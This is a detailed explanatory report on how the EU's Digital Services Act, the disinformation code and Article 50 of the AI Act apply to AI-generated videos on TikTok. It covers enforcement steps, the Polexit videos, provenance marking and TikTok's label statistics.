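# TikTok's duties on AI-generated content under EU law: the Digital Services Act, the disinformation code and Article 50 of the AI Act

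## The rules that apply to an AI-generated video on TikTok

TikTok, a short-video platform, reports 135.9 million monthly users in the European Union, according to the European Commission's list of the largest platforms, updated on 6 November 2026. Some of what those users watch is AI-generated content, which TikTok shortens to AIGC. This means images, video or sound that AI made or significantly altered.

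Three sets of EU rules can apply to an AI-generated video on TikTok, and none covers every stage from generation to viewing. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs TikTok as a platform. A voluntary code on disinformation operates under the DSA. Article 50 of the AI Act governs the companies that offer AI generators and the people who use them professionally. Because these rules place responsibility on different parties, whether a missing label is TikTok's failure depends on the rule in question.

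### The Digital Services Act

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, has been in force since 16 November 2022. It covers intermediary services, which are companies that carry or host material supplied by others. Its stated aim, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022), is a "safe, predictable and reliable online environment". Every intermediary is conditionally exempt from liability for what its users post. Hosting services have additional duties, online platforms have more, and the largest platforms have the most. Lucas Henrique Muniz da Conceição, the legal researcher interviewed in the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok Under the DSA*, stresses that the law regulates the procedures and safeguards by which companies govern content, rather than content as such.

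The general layers of the DSA apply to a video whether or not AI made it. If someone uses a cloned voice to commit fraud, TikTok must deal with a report about it because fraud is illegal, and it would have to do the same if an actor had done the voice. Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen explained in a parliamentary answer of 7 January 2025 that the DSA sets no specific level of resources for content moderation, but that TikTok must enforce its own moderation rules diligently, objectively and proportionately (Virkkunen, 2025). So if TikTok's rules require a label on realistic AI video, the DSA obliges TikTok to enforce that requirement properly.

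On 25 April 2023, the European Commission designated the first 17 very large online platforms, including TikTok, and two very large online search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2023). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population (Peers, 2026). Designated companies had four months to comply with additional duties. Every year TikTok must assess the systemic risks named in Article 34 of the DSA, such as harm to elections or civic discourse, that arise from the platform's design, operation or use. It must then reduce those risks and submit to an independent audit. It must also give researchers access to publicly available data, publish a repository of all the ads it shows, and let users opt out of recommendations that rely on profiling.

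The DSA addresses AI-generated video specifically through these risk duties. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent marking of deceptive deep fakes among the measures a platform may take. Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes* treats this provision as the core of the DSA's approach to deep fakes.

The Commission supervises the added duties. National authorities, called Digital Services Coordinators, supervise smaller platforms and cooperate with the Commission on the large ones. TikTok's EU company has its seat in Ireland, so its coordinator is the Irish one. Enforcement has several steps, which news reports often confuse. A request for information is a formal demand for facts or documents and implies no breach. Opening proceedings starts a formal investigation. In preliminary findings, the Commission sets out a suspected breach, which the company can contest. Only a non-compliance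 decision establishes a breach, and it can carry a fine of up to 6% of total worldwide annual turnover, according to European Interest's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Between May 2025 and 6 November 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok five times. It has also accepted binding commitments from the company twice. The Commission has fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million, but its list shows no fine for TikTok.

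### The disinformation code

The signatories of the disinformation code wrote it themselves. According to the European Commission, industry players agreed on a first version in 2018, and 34 signatories presented a much stronger one on 16 June 2022. The 2022 version contains 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, on matters ranging from advertising revenue to fact-checking. Signatories undertake to reduce manipulative behaviour, including malicious deep fakes, fake accounts and bot networks. Commitment 15 specifically concerns AI systems.

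The Code of Practice on Disinformation became a code of conduct under the DSA in 2025. Article 45 of the DSA provides for voluntary codes of conduct aimed at significant systemic risks, and Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, identifies disinformation as one way such risks harm society and democracy. In January 2025 the signatories, including TikTok, submitted the documents for the conversion. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national coordinators together, approved it on 13 February (European Commission, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025). The conversion took effect on 1 July 2025, and auditors could examine the commitments from that date, according to CDE Almería's reprint of the Commission's announcement, *Commission endorses the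 integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

The conversion changed the code's legal weight. The Commission may now treat full adherence as an appropriate way of reducing risk under the DSA, though it is not obliged to, and the yearly independent audit covers compliance with the commitments. Under recital 104, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, taking part in a code does not in itself create a presumption of compliance. TikTok could keep every commitment it signed, and the Commission could still find that it had left an election risk unaddressed.

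Signing the code remains voluntary, and companies choose which measures to sign up to. For example, TikTok did not subscribe to Measure 1.1, which is about keeping disinformation out of advertisements and advertisements away from disinformation. TikTok's *Report September 2025* (2025) has "N/A" where the policies and data for that measure would go. An auditor can only test a company against commitments it has made, so measures it hasn't signed up to are not audited under the code, although the DSA's own duties still apply in full.

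Platforms have no duty to sign the code, but they are under some pressure to do so. King, O'Keeffe and English (2025) explain in *EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation Integrated into DSA* that if a platform refuses to take part in a code without a proper explanation, the Commission can take the refusal into account when it decides whether the platform has infringed the DSA.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

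Article 50 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets transparency rules for AI systems, and two of them matter most for video. A provider, roughly the company that offers an AI generator under its own name, must mark the output in machine-readable form. A deployer, roughly anyone who uses the generator other than for personal, non-professional purposes, must label deep fakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. A platform that merely carries other people's videos is not a deployer, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market before that day had extra time, until 2 December 2026, but only for the marking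 duty, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Because of the two dates, an unmarked or unlabelled AI video on TikTok is not evidence of a breach until one knows roughly when someone generated it. Suppose an advertiser used a generator from 2025 to make a deep fake of a celebrity in September 2026. The advertiser had to label it, but the file itself could lawfully carry no mark because the generator's provider was still within the grace period. Deployers need not go back and label content generated before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages them to.

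The Commission's guidelines are not binding, even after adoption, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The guidelines apply only from adoption, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

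### Marks, labels and how marks get lost

Marking means putting a machine-readable signal in a file to show its AI origin. Labelling means telling viewers of that origin in a notice they can see or hear. The difference matters legally because a deployer cannot rely on the mark that a provider embedded in the file. The European Commission expects a disclosure that people can perceive "without need for any specific technical tools", such as a caption on the screen or a spoken notice.

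If a generator marks a file and a platform's software checks for that mark at upload, the platform can label the video without relying on the uploader's honesty. This works only if the mark reaches the platform intact, and the two main marking techniques differ a lot in what they survive.

Content Credentials are a signed form of metadata, the information that a file holds alongside its picture and sound, such as the date and camera model in a phone photograph. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), sets the standard. When a generator that follows the standard saves a video, it adds a record of which tool made the file and that the tool used AI. The record includes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the content, which no longer matches if anyone alters that content. The generator then signs the record with a cryptographic key. Editing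 programs can add entries and sign again, which builds up a history of the file. Anyone with a checking tool can later confirm who signed the record and whether the file still matches it. A valid signature doesn't prove that the scene happened, and a video without a record may still be AI-generated.

The weakness of this method is that the record is stored in the file's metadata, not in the picture itself. When a messaging app or an editor re-encodes a video, for instance to make it smaller, it compresses the frames again and writes a new file. It keeps the old metadata only if its developers designed it to. Even an exact copy of the record would fail the check, because the new file no longer matches the old hash. The software would have to sign a new record that refers to the earlier one. Screen recording captures only what the phone's display shows and saves it as a new video, without the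 original file's credentials. People can do either of these things without any skill or intent to deceive.

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself. The generator changes many pixels, or the sound wave, by amounts too small for people to notice, in an arrangement that a matching detector can find. Copying the picture copies the pattern, so a good watermark often survives re-encoding and may survive a screen recording. Heavy compression, cropping, filters or a deliberate attack can still weaken it until the detector misses it. Access is a further difficulty: a detector generally finds only the kind of watermark its makers designed it for, and TikTok cannot look for another company's watermark unless that company makes a detector available. (People also use "watermark" for a visible logo in the corner of a video. If the logo shows viewers that AI made the video, it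 works as a label, and anyone can crop it out.)

Article 50 requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Content Credentials are interoperable, because any company can read the open standard, but they are not very robust. Watermarks tend to be more robust but less interoperable. This is presumably why the transparency code, a separate voluntary code of June 2026 that supports Article 50, calls for several layers of machine-readable marking. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have accepted that code as an adequate means of showing compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). A company that does not join the code must show compliance in some other way and may receive more requests for information.

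### Who enforces the rules, and what a breach can cost

The Commission helps enforce both laws against TikTok. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement of Article 50, but an amending law of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the sole enforcer for AI systems built into a very large online platform. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office's exclusive power covers the provider of such a system, but it covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. The AI Office therefore supervises a generator that TikTok offers inside its own app, while a national authority deals with an unrelated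 advertising agency that uses the generator to post an unlabelled deep fake. The AI Office also supervises, with some exceptions, generators whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model.

A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of total worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day to make a company obey its orders. The disinformation code has no fines. A signatory that breaks a commitment may lose credit for reducing risk, but it can be fined only if the Commission finds a breach of the DSA itself.

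| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires for AI-generated content | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, added duties for very large online platforms | TikTok, since its designation | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from AI-generated content; prominent marking of deceptive deep fakes is one possible measure | European Commission | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
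| Disinformation code | Signatories, for the commitments they chose | Act against malicious deep fakes and other manipulative behaviour; Commitment 15 on AI systems | No enforcer of its own; independent auditors check commitments yearly and the Commission can weigh adherence under the DSA | None under the code itself |
| Article 50 of the AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Providers mark output; deployers label deep fakes | AI Office for generators built into TikTok and certain others; otherwise national market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

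## Assessing and reducing the risks under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's additional duties for TikTok concern systemic risk, and the Act sets no rule for what TikTok must do with a particular AI-generated video. Compliance therefore depends more on documents and systems than on any single video, and much of the evidence becomes public late.

### The yearly cycle

The yearly assessment under Article 34 covers four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, including gender-based violence. AI-generated content has no separate group, so a cloned voice in a scam falls under illegal content, and an invented speech by a candidate falls under civic discourse and elections. TikTok must assess how severe and probable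 each risk is. It must also examine how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affect these risks, and how outsiders could manipulate the service with fake accounts or automation.

TikTok must carry out an extra assessment before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in points for watching videos, in France and Spain, and the Commission suspected that it had skipped this assessment. According to the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned of interim measures. TikTok had suspended the functions by 24 April, and in August the Commission accepted binding commitments from the company. A new video generator inside the app could plausibly trigger the same duty.

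Article 35 then requires TikTok to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks identified in the assessment. Under Article 37, an independent auditor paid by TikTok checks compliance every year and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor adds recommendations, and TikTok has a month to set out how it will follow them or why it won't.

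Under Article 42, TikTok must publish the audit report, the risk assessment and the list of measures within three months of receiving the audit report. Since the audit covers a whole year, an assessment can be more than a year old when the public first reads it. TikTok may remove confidential passages from the public version, but the Commission and the Irish coordinator receive the full text.

### Why there is no flat duty to label

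Article 35(1)(k) describes two things a platform can do about deceptive images, sound or video, a category close to what the AI Act calls deep fakes. It can mark the material prominently where users see it, and it can give users an easy tool for indicating such material. "Users" includes both uploaders and viewers, so the description covers TikTok's switch for declaring one's own AI video and would also cover a button for flagging someone else's.

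Article 35 requires TikTok to take effective measures against the risks. It lists eleven examples of what these "may include", from changing the recommender system to enforcing the terms of service better, and point (k) is the last of them. A single unlabelled deep fake is therefore not in itself a breach of Article 35. To establish a breach, the Commission would have to show that the risk existed and that TikTok's measures, taken together, did not deal with it adequately.

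TikTok could label every deep fake it finds and still fall short of its duty to reduce risks if its feed kept recommending fraudulent ones to people who ignore labels. In theory, it could also comply by other means, without labels. That would be hard to defend now that TikTok's own rules require labels on realistic AI video, because Article 34 requires a platform to assess, among other factors, any failure to enforce its own terms.

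### What the published assessments and audits reveal

TikTok and the other designated services published their second set of risk reports in November 2025. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy, compared how the first and second sets covered elections and civic discourse and found no substantive change. The digital-rights organisation EFF had counted eight pages on elections and civic discourse in an earlier TikTok report, which is little space for a subject that includes foreign influence operations, political advertising and synthetic media.

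In the second round of audits, nineteen services received negative opinions, by the accounting firm KPMG's count. Only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and only Snapchat a positive one with comments, so TikTok is very probably among the nineteen. But under the Commission's audit rules, one failed obligation makes the whole opinion negative, and the obligations range from complaint handling to advertising archives. Because almost every service received a negative opinion, it is weak evidence about TikTok in particular and no evidence about deep fakes. The auditor's separate conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 are the relevant ones for AI-generated content.

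The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that consistent and reliable metrics would considerably strengthen both risk assessment and mitigation. For AI video, a useful metric would be the share of realistic AI videos that carry a label by the time they reach a large audience. The number of labels applied is a poor substitute because nobody knows how many videos needed one. The institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) examines whether TikTok's measures work by comparing the company's EU risk assessments with material from lawsuits in the United States.

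### How the Commission tests a risk assessment

The clearest recent example is the Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 on the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos at the centre of the app. The finding does not concern AI-generated content. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission calls the problem a "rabbit hole effect".

The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither adequately assessed nor did enough to reduce the risks of its For You feed, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which draws on the press release. The feed treats watching and liking as signs of interest and recommends more of the same, so someone who lingers on videos about weight loss or isolation can get an endless supply of them. The Commission identified mental health as the likely harm, and minors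 and vulnerable adults as the people most exposed to it. TikTok disputes the findings.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Its preliminary finding in July concerns a setting that lets minors make their accounts public. The Commission objects that even people without a TikTok account may then be able to see what they post (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

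None of the five preliminary findings against TikTok since May 2025 concerns AI-generated content. Regulators have recently prioritised minors. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) discusses their protection in its opening chapter, before any individual risk. If the Commission did bring a case about AI video, it would presumably start with a risk such as the feed promoting realistic fakes because they earn watch time, and ask where TikTok had analysed that risk. Unlabelled videos would support such a case but would not be enough to make it.

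### The generative AI requests of March 2024

On 14 March 2024, the Commission sent TikTok a request for information about generative AI. It sent requests to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and X the same day. *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) gives the legal basis as Article 67, the power to demand information, applied to the duties in Articles 34 and 35.

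Irish Legal News' *EU asks online platforms how they're minimising AI risks* reports that the Commission requested information and internal documents on how the companies assessed and reduced the effects of generative AI on elections, illegal content, fundamental rights, gender-based violence, minors, mental well-being, personal data, consumers and intellectual property. The questions covered both the creation and the spread of AI content. A platform can build safeguards into a generator it offers, but it can only detect, label, demote or remove videos made with someone else's.

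Answers on elections were due first, ahead of the European Parliament elections that June. Irish Legal News and the Associated Press story in ClickOnDetroit, *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms* (2024), give 5 April as the deadline for those answers and 26 April for everything else. The Assam Tribune's *EU targets Big Tech platforms on GenAI risks ahead of elections* gives 3 April for the first deadline. The 5 April date is better supported, and the difference does not affect any conclusion about TikTok's compliance.

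The Commission does not publish companies' replies to such requests, so its later actions are the only public sign of how TikTok answered. In Bing's case, the Commission followed up with a second, tougher request. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) records that on 17 May the Commission demanded internal documents and data missing from Bing's first reply, with a deadline of 27 May. It suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA over false AI answers, viral deep fakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Because this request was a formal decision, the Commission could fine Microsoft up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover, plus periodic penalties, if it did not reply. X also had to supply more detail on its generative AI measures that month as part of an existing investigation,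 according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*.

TikTok received no comparable follow-up. The Commission's list shows four later requests to the company, all in 2024. Two in April concerned TikTok Lite, one in October concerned recommender systems, and the last, described in the European Commission's *Commission sends additional request for information to TikTok* (2024), concerned information manipulation around the Romanian elections. The Commission has never published an assessment of TikTok's answers on AI. It may have found them satisfactory, or it may equally have turned to other subjects.

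### The election guidelines

On 26 March 2024, twelve days after the requests, the Commission published guidelines on reducing risks to elections. The European Commission's *Kommission veröffentlicht im Rahmen des Gesetzes über digitale Dienste Leitlinien* (2024) says they include specific guidance for that June's European elections, but they apply to elections generally. The dangers of generative AI, as The Decoder summarises them, include synthetic content that misleads voters about politicians, events or polls, and chatbots that invent facts.

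The recommended measures also distinguish between creating content and spreading it. If a platform offers a generator, it should make the output detectable, for example with watermarks, and test the tool for election-related misuse. Platforms that carry other people's material should label deceptive fakes clearly, give users a simple way to label their own, and adapt their moderation to find the rest.

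These are recommendations, but a company that ignores them must show the Commission that what it did instead was equally effective, according to Eunews (2024). Around an election, then, labelling is no longer just one of eleven options, and TikTok should either do it or be ready to explain why it didn't.

### The Polexit videos

In December 2025, a TikTok channel began publishing AI-generated videos of young women wearing Polish national symbols and calling for "Polexit", Poland's departure from the EU. Notes from Poland's *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (2025) reports that the channel had existed since May 2023 under another name, with English videos unrelated to Poland, and changed its name and subject on 13 December. One post drew more than 100,000 views, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish government calls on Brussels to stop TikTok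 videos calling for Polexit* (2026).

The Polish government's spokesman said this was undoubtedly Russian disinformation and pointed to Russian syntax in some of the spoken texts. The syntax suggests Russian involvement but is weak proof of who ran the channel. The change of name and language is better evidence of deception, though not of Russian involvement.

On 29 December, Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, wrote to the Commission alleging that TikTok lacked adequate moderation of AI-generated content and effective transparency about its origin (Standerski, 2025, *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform*).

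| Poland's request | Public outcome by 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open proceedings over suspected failures in risk management and moderation | No new proceedings on the Commission's list |
| Make TikTok report on the content's scale, nature and reach, and on its removal | No formal request for information on the list; informal "exchanges" with TikTok |
| Consider interim measures to limit the spread | None on the list |
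| Coordinate with Poland's Digital Services Coordinator and report the outcome to national authorities | Contact with Polish authorities and a request to them for material |

The third request depended on the first, because the DSA allows interim measures only within proceedings that could lead to a non-compliance decision.

Notes from Poland, citing the news site Interia, reports that TikTok removed the channel after numerous complaints from individual users. The company also said it had taken down some of the content for breaking its guidelines. If user complaints prompted the removal, that counts against TikTok's detection, because a platform could look on its own for patterns such as a dormant English-language account turning overnight into a Polish political channel with synthetic presenters.

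Press accounts overstated the Commission's response. heise online's *AI disinformation on TikTok* opened by reporting, based on a Politico newsletter, that the Commission had launched an investigation. But the spokesperson it cites said only that the Commission was gathering details and assessing whether TikTok had met its obligations. When the Commission asked Poland for material, Standerski called the request part of the preparations for proceedings, European Newsroom (2026) reported on 2 January. That was the minister's interpretation, and no proceedings followed.

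The Commission made its fullest public statement on 23 February 2026 (MLex, *EU Commission, TikTok exchange about AI-generated content backing Polish exit from EU*, 2026). Answering a Polish member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said that the Commission knew of the videos, that it had been in exchanges with TikTok and third parties about the account or accounts, and that investigations were ongoing. *EU targets TikTok over pro-Polexit campaign in Poland* (Bonini, 2026) presents this as a sign of a coming crackdown, but the remark about investigations referred to proceedings the Commission had already opened. The list covers only the main enforcement steps, so less visible work may have continued, and the Commission may be using the Polish material in an existing case.

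### The objection from free speech

Wanting Poland to leave the EU is a lawful opinion, and two surveys in December 2025 found that a quarter of Poles held it. One of the synthetic women says, "I've had enough of Poland governed from Brussels," and a real woman could say the same on TikTok without breaking any rule. Critics of the DSA fear that pressure over "disinformation" will get such speech removed. In a parliamentary question, *Commission interference in the Polish presidential elections*, the Polish conservative Müller (2025) asked on what legal basis the Commission wanted platforms to remove political content that it had itself categorised as disinformation.

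The Commission responds that the DSA regulates systems, not opinions. In a parliamentary reply of 13 January 2026, Virkkunen (2026) stated that national law and, exceptionally, other EU laws define which content is illegal, while the DSA does not. Virkkunen added that the DSA protects lawful posts from over-removal by requiring platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, and that appeals have already restored millions of items. Article 35 itself requires platforms to consider the effect of their measures on fundamental rights.

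This account of the law is right, but it is less convincing as a description of what Poland asked for. Poland's third request was for measures against AI-generated content "encouraging the withdrawal" of Poland from the EU, which singles out the videos by their message. A request about undeclared synthetic presenters and disguised accounts would have covered the same channel and applied equally to a pro-EU channel built the same way. Standerski's later wording, about mass posting of AI-generated content that violates TikTok's rules, comes closer to that standard.

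Labelling a video intrudes on speech far less than removing it, because the opinion stays up and viewers learn that the speaker does not exist. Informal exchanges between the Commission and a platform are harder to scrutinise than a formal decision, which TikTok could challenge in court. In this respect, the proceedings that Poland wanted would have protected the critics better than the informal contacts that took place.

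### The Romanian election proceedings

The Commission has an open case against TikTok on elections. In late 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services alleged cyberattacks and influence operations, amid claims that TikTok had amplified the candidate Călin Georgescu. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve evidence on 5 December and opened proceedings on 17 December. As quoted by EFF, the proceedings focus on TikTok's recommender systems, especially the risk of coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation, and on its policies on political advertisements and paid political content. This description does not mention AI-generated content, although a network of fake accounts can use it.

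Almost two years later the case has produced no preliminary finding. In October 2026 the Commission was still seeking evidence and further information from TikTok, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The Commission's list of steps, which runs to 6 November, includes no later ones in the election case. The DSA sets no deadline for closing proceedings.

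## Reading TikTok's reports and checking its labels

Most public evidence on TikTok's labels comes from the company's own reports under the disinformation code and from outside tests. The reports are detailed, but they mainly give figures for content that TikTok caught.

### What TikTok signed

Commitment 15 of the disinformation code covers signatories, including TikTok, that develop or operate AI systems and also spread AI-generated or manipulated content through their services. They commit to "take into consideration" the transparency obligations and the list of prohibited manipulative practices in the "proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act", which is a weaker promise than complying with them. The code dates from June 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) still reproduces the old wording. The commitment is best read as now referring to the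 Act as adopted, with its transparency rules in Article 50 and its prohibitions in Article 5.

The commitment has two measures. Under Measure 15.1, signatories establish or confirm policies against prohibited manipulative practices for AI systems that generate or manipulate content, for example by warning users and proactively detecting such content. Under Measure 15.2, they need policies to ensure that the algorithms they use to detect, moderate and penalise content are trustworthy, respect users' rights and do not unlawfully manipulate users' behaviour. Because both measures require policies, a platform with a good policy and poor results could plausibly still pass an audit of them.

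TikTok's subscription document of January 2025 lists the measures that the company accepted and declined. These are the ones that bear most directly on synthetic media and provenance, meaning where a file came from and how people edited it:

| Measure | Subject | TikTok's choice | TikTok's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1–14.3 | Manipulative behaviour, including malicious deep fakes | Accepted | None |
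| 15.1 | Policies on manipulative uses of generative AI | Accepted | Compliance with the AI Act is outside the audit |
| 15.2 | Trustworthy moderation algorithms | Accepted | None |
| 20.1–20.2 | Tools for users to check provenance and authenticity | Declined | Tools and standards are still new and being tested |
| 21.2 | Targeted warnings or updates to users | Declined | TikTok does not currently deploy them |
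| 21.3 | Labelling and warning systems | Declined | TikTok does not currently use them |

In its comment on Measure 15.1, TikTok says auditors should examine its policies, processes and tools for labelling AI-generated content and responding to harmful examples, but should not consider the AI Act. If auditors accept this, a good result on Commitment 15 is not evidence that TikTok complies with Article 50.

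TikTok's refusal of Measures 20.1 and 20.2 is harder to defend now than it was in January 2025. TikTok called the C2PA standard, the one behind Content Credentials, too immature to rely on, but said in the same comment that it was the first in the industry to implement it. In July 2026 it announced that it was joining the C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), which means it now helps to run the standard.

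In its comment on Measure 21.3, TikTok presumably meant labels about whether a video is accurate, since Commitment 21 is about fact-checks and warnings. AI labels only concern how a video was made. That would explain why the comment looks odd from a company that labels millions of AI videos.

### How a video gets its label

TikTok's own rule requires users to disclose AI-generated or manipulated content that shows fake people, places or events that look real. For example, users must label a video of a synthetic woman talking to the camera, but not one of an animated dragon. The rule applies to hobbyists as well as professionals.

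An uploader can comply by switching on a toggle, which TikTok introduced in September 2023. Viewers then see the tag "Creator labelled as AI-generated". TikTok also accepts a sticker or a caption with a word such as "synthetic" or "altered".

TikTok can also apply its own label, which reads "AI-generated". It does so when someone uses one of TikTok's AI effects or uploads a file whose Content Credentials show that it was made with AI. TikTok began checking images and videos for these credentials in May 2024 and planned to add audio-only content later (TikTok, 2024). TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) describes the company's own detection models as another source of labels. The uploader cannot remove an automatic label.

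A video can lose its Content Credentials, for instance through screen recording. The uploader can still label it with the toggle, but if they dishonestly leave it off, only the detection models or a later report can lead to a label. TikTok has published no detailed information about how accurate those models are.

TikTok acknowledged the problem of lost labels in November 2025 and announced an invisible watermark that only it can read. The company said it would add the watermark to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. If someone downloads such a video, edits it and posts it again, TikTok may still recognise it. The watermark does not help TikTok recognise a video that lost its credentials before it was first uploaded there.

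TikTok bans some AI videos even if they are labelled. It prohibits misleading AI-generated or edited media that falsely shows a crisis event or appears to come from an authoritative source, such as a news organisation. It also bans fakes that show public figures in certain situations, such as committing a crime, endorsing a product or taking a position on an election. TikTok protects private adults if it learns that someone used their likeness without permission, and stricter rules cover anyone who appears to be under 18. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* reports that TikTok widened the wording of its guidelines to cover content that is misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals, "even with labels".

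TikTok looks for banned material using automated detection, alerts from experts and fact-checkers, keyword searches and user reports, according to its *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*. When it identifies a misleading clip spreading elsewhere, it tries to detect similar versions automatically. If a fake news broadcast appears on TikTok without a label, the missing label matters less than the video still being up, because TikTok's rules require the company to remove it.

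### What the label counts show

The code's website shows only one AI column from TikTok's report for July to December 2025, the number of videos with the automatic label. The full PDF, TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, also gives figures for creator labels, removals and views. The report for January to June 2025 has the same columns and describes the counting in the same words, so the two periods are reasonably comparable.

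| EU total, unless stated | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos with the automatic label | 5,414,577 | 22,326,352 | 4.1 times |
| of which Germany | 827,880 | 3,887,735 | 4.7 times |
| of which Romania | 302,970 | 1,826,466 | 6.0 times |
| Videos with the creator label | 8,693,946 | 10,145,261 | 1.2 times |
| Videos removed under the AI and edited-media policy | 24,213 | 170,680 | 7.0 times |
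| Views of the removed videos | 213,218,212 | 513,378,491 | 2.4 times |

Automatic labels quadrupled while creator labels rose by only 17%. Better or broader detection probably explains a good part of the rise in automatic labels, because creators' own labels would probably have grown faster if the only change had been people posting more AI video. The new AI videos may also have come from people who disclose less, or creators may have stopped using the toggle once they saw TikTok labelling videos for them.

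The ratio of automatic labels to creator labels varies a lot by country. In France, TikTok applied 1.3 automatic labels for every creator label in the second half of 2025. The ratio was 1.6 in Germany, 4.7 in Romania and 9.3 in Slovakia. A high ratio could mean that uploaders disclose less, or that they often use TikTok's AI effects, which trigger the automatic label even when nobody is trying to deceive.

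Raw country totals mostly reflect size, so they need a denominator. The best one is TikTok's monthly users. For the whole EU, the company's March 2026 report gives TikTok's figure of 178 million. (The 135.9 million on the Commission's list is a figure that TikTok reported in October 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.) The calculation is:

22,326,352 automatic labels ÷ 178 million users = about 125 labelled videos per 1,000 monthly users over six months

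With 170 million users in the first half of 2025, the equivalent figure was about 32. For single countries, population can replace users as a rougher denominator. Germany has about 84 million inhabitants and Romania about 19 million, which gives 46 automatic labels per 1,000 people in Germany and 96 in Romania.

So Romania has twice Germany's rate, although its total is less than half as large. This doesn't mean that Romanians see twice as many deceptive videos. TikTok may be more popular there, and the table sorts videos by where people posted them, but people in Romania also watch videos from abroad.

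### What the counts leave out

Signatories are supposed to use indicator SLI 14.2.4 to report estimates of manipulative content, and the views and engagement it gets, as a percentage of all content, views and engagement on the service. TikTok gives ratios there for fake accounts (2.46%) and impersonation accounts (0.005%), although it divides them by monthly users. For AI-generated content, it gives only the number of labelled videos.

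That number cannot show how many videos TikTok missed. If no video carries both labels, about 32.5 million videos had one or the other in the second half of 2025. TikTok and its users would then have covered 81% of the videos that needed a label if there were 40 million of them, or 16% if there were 200 million. TikTok's report is equally consistent with both totals. Both percentages are also too high, because some of the labelled videos weren't realistic enough to need a label.

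The count also gives a video with ten views the same weight as one with ten million. It gives full weight to labels added after a video has gone viral, even though most of the video's viewers never saw them.

The removal figures have similar limits. The policy covers edited media as well as AI, so the 170,680 removals can include ordinary videos with misleading cuts. An AI-made video that breaks a different rule, such as the ban on nudity, may be counted under that rule instead. Mobile Marketing Reads reports that TikTok's separate transparency report under the DSA puts all content removals for the same six months at 112 million. On a rough comparison, the AI and edited-media policy accounts for about one removal in 650.

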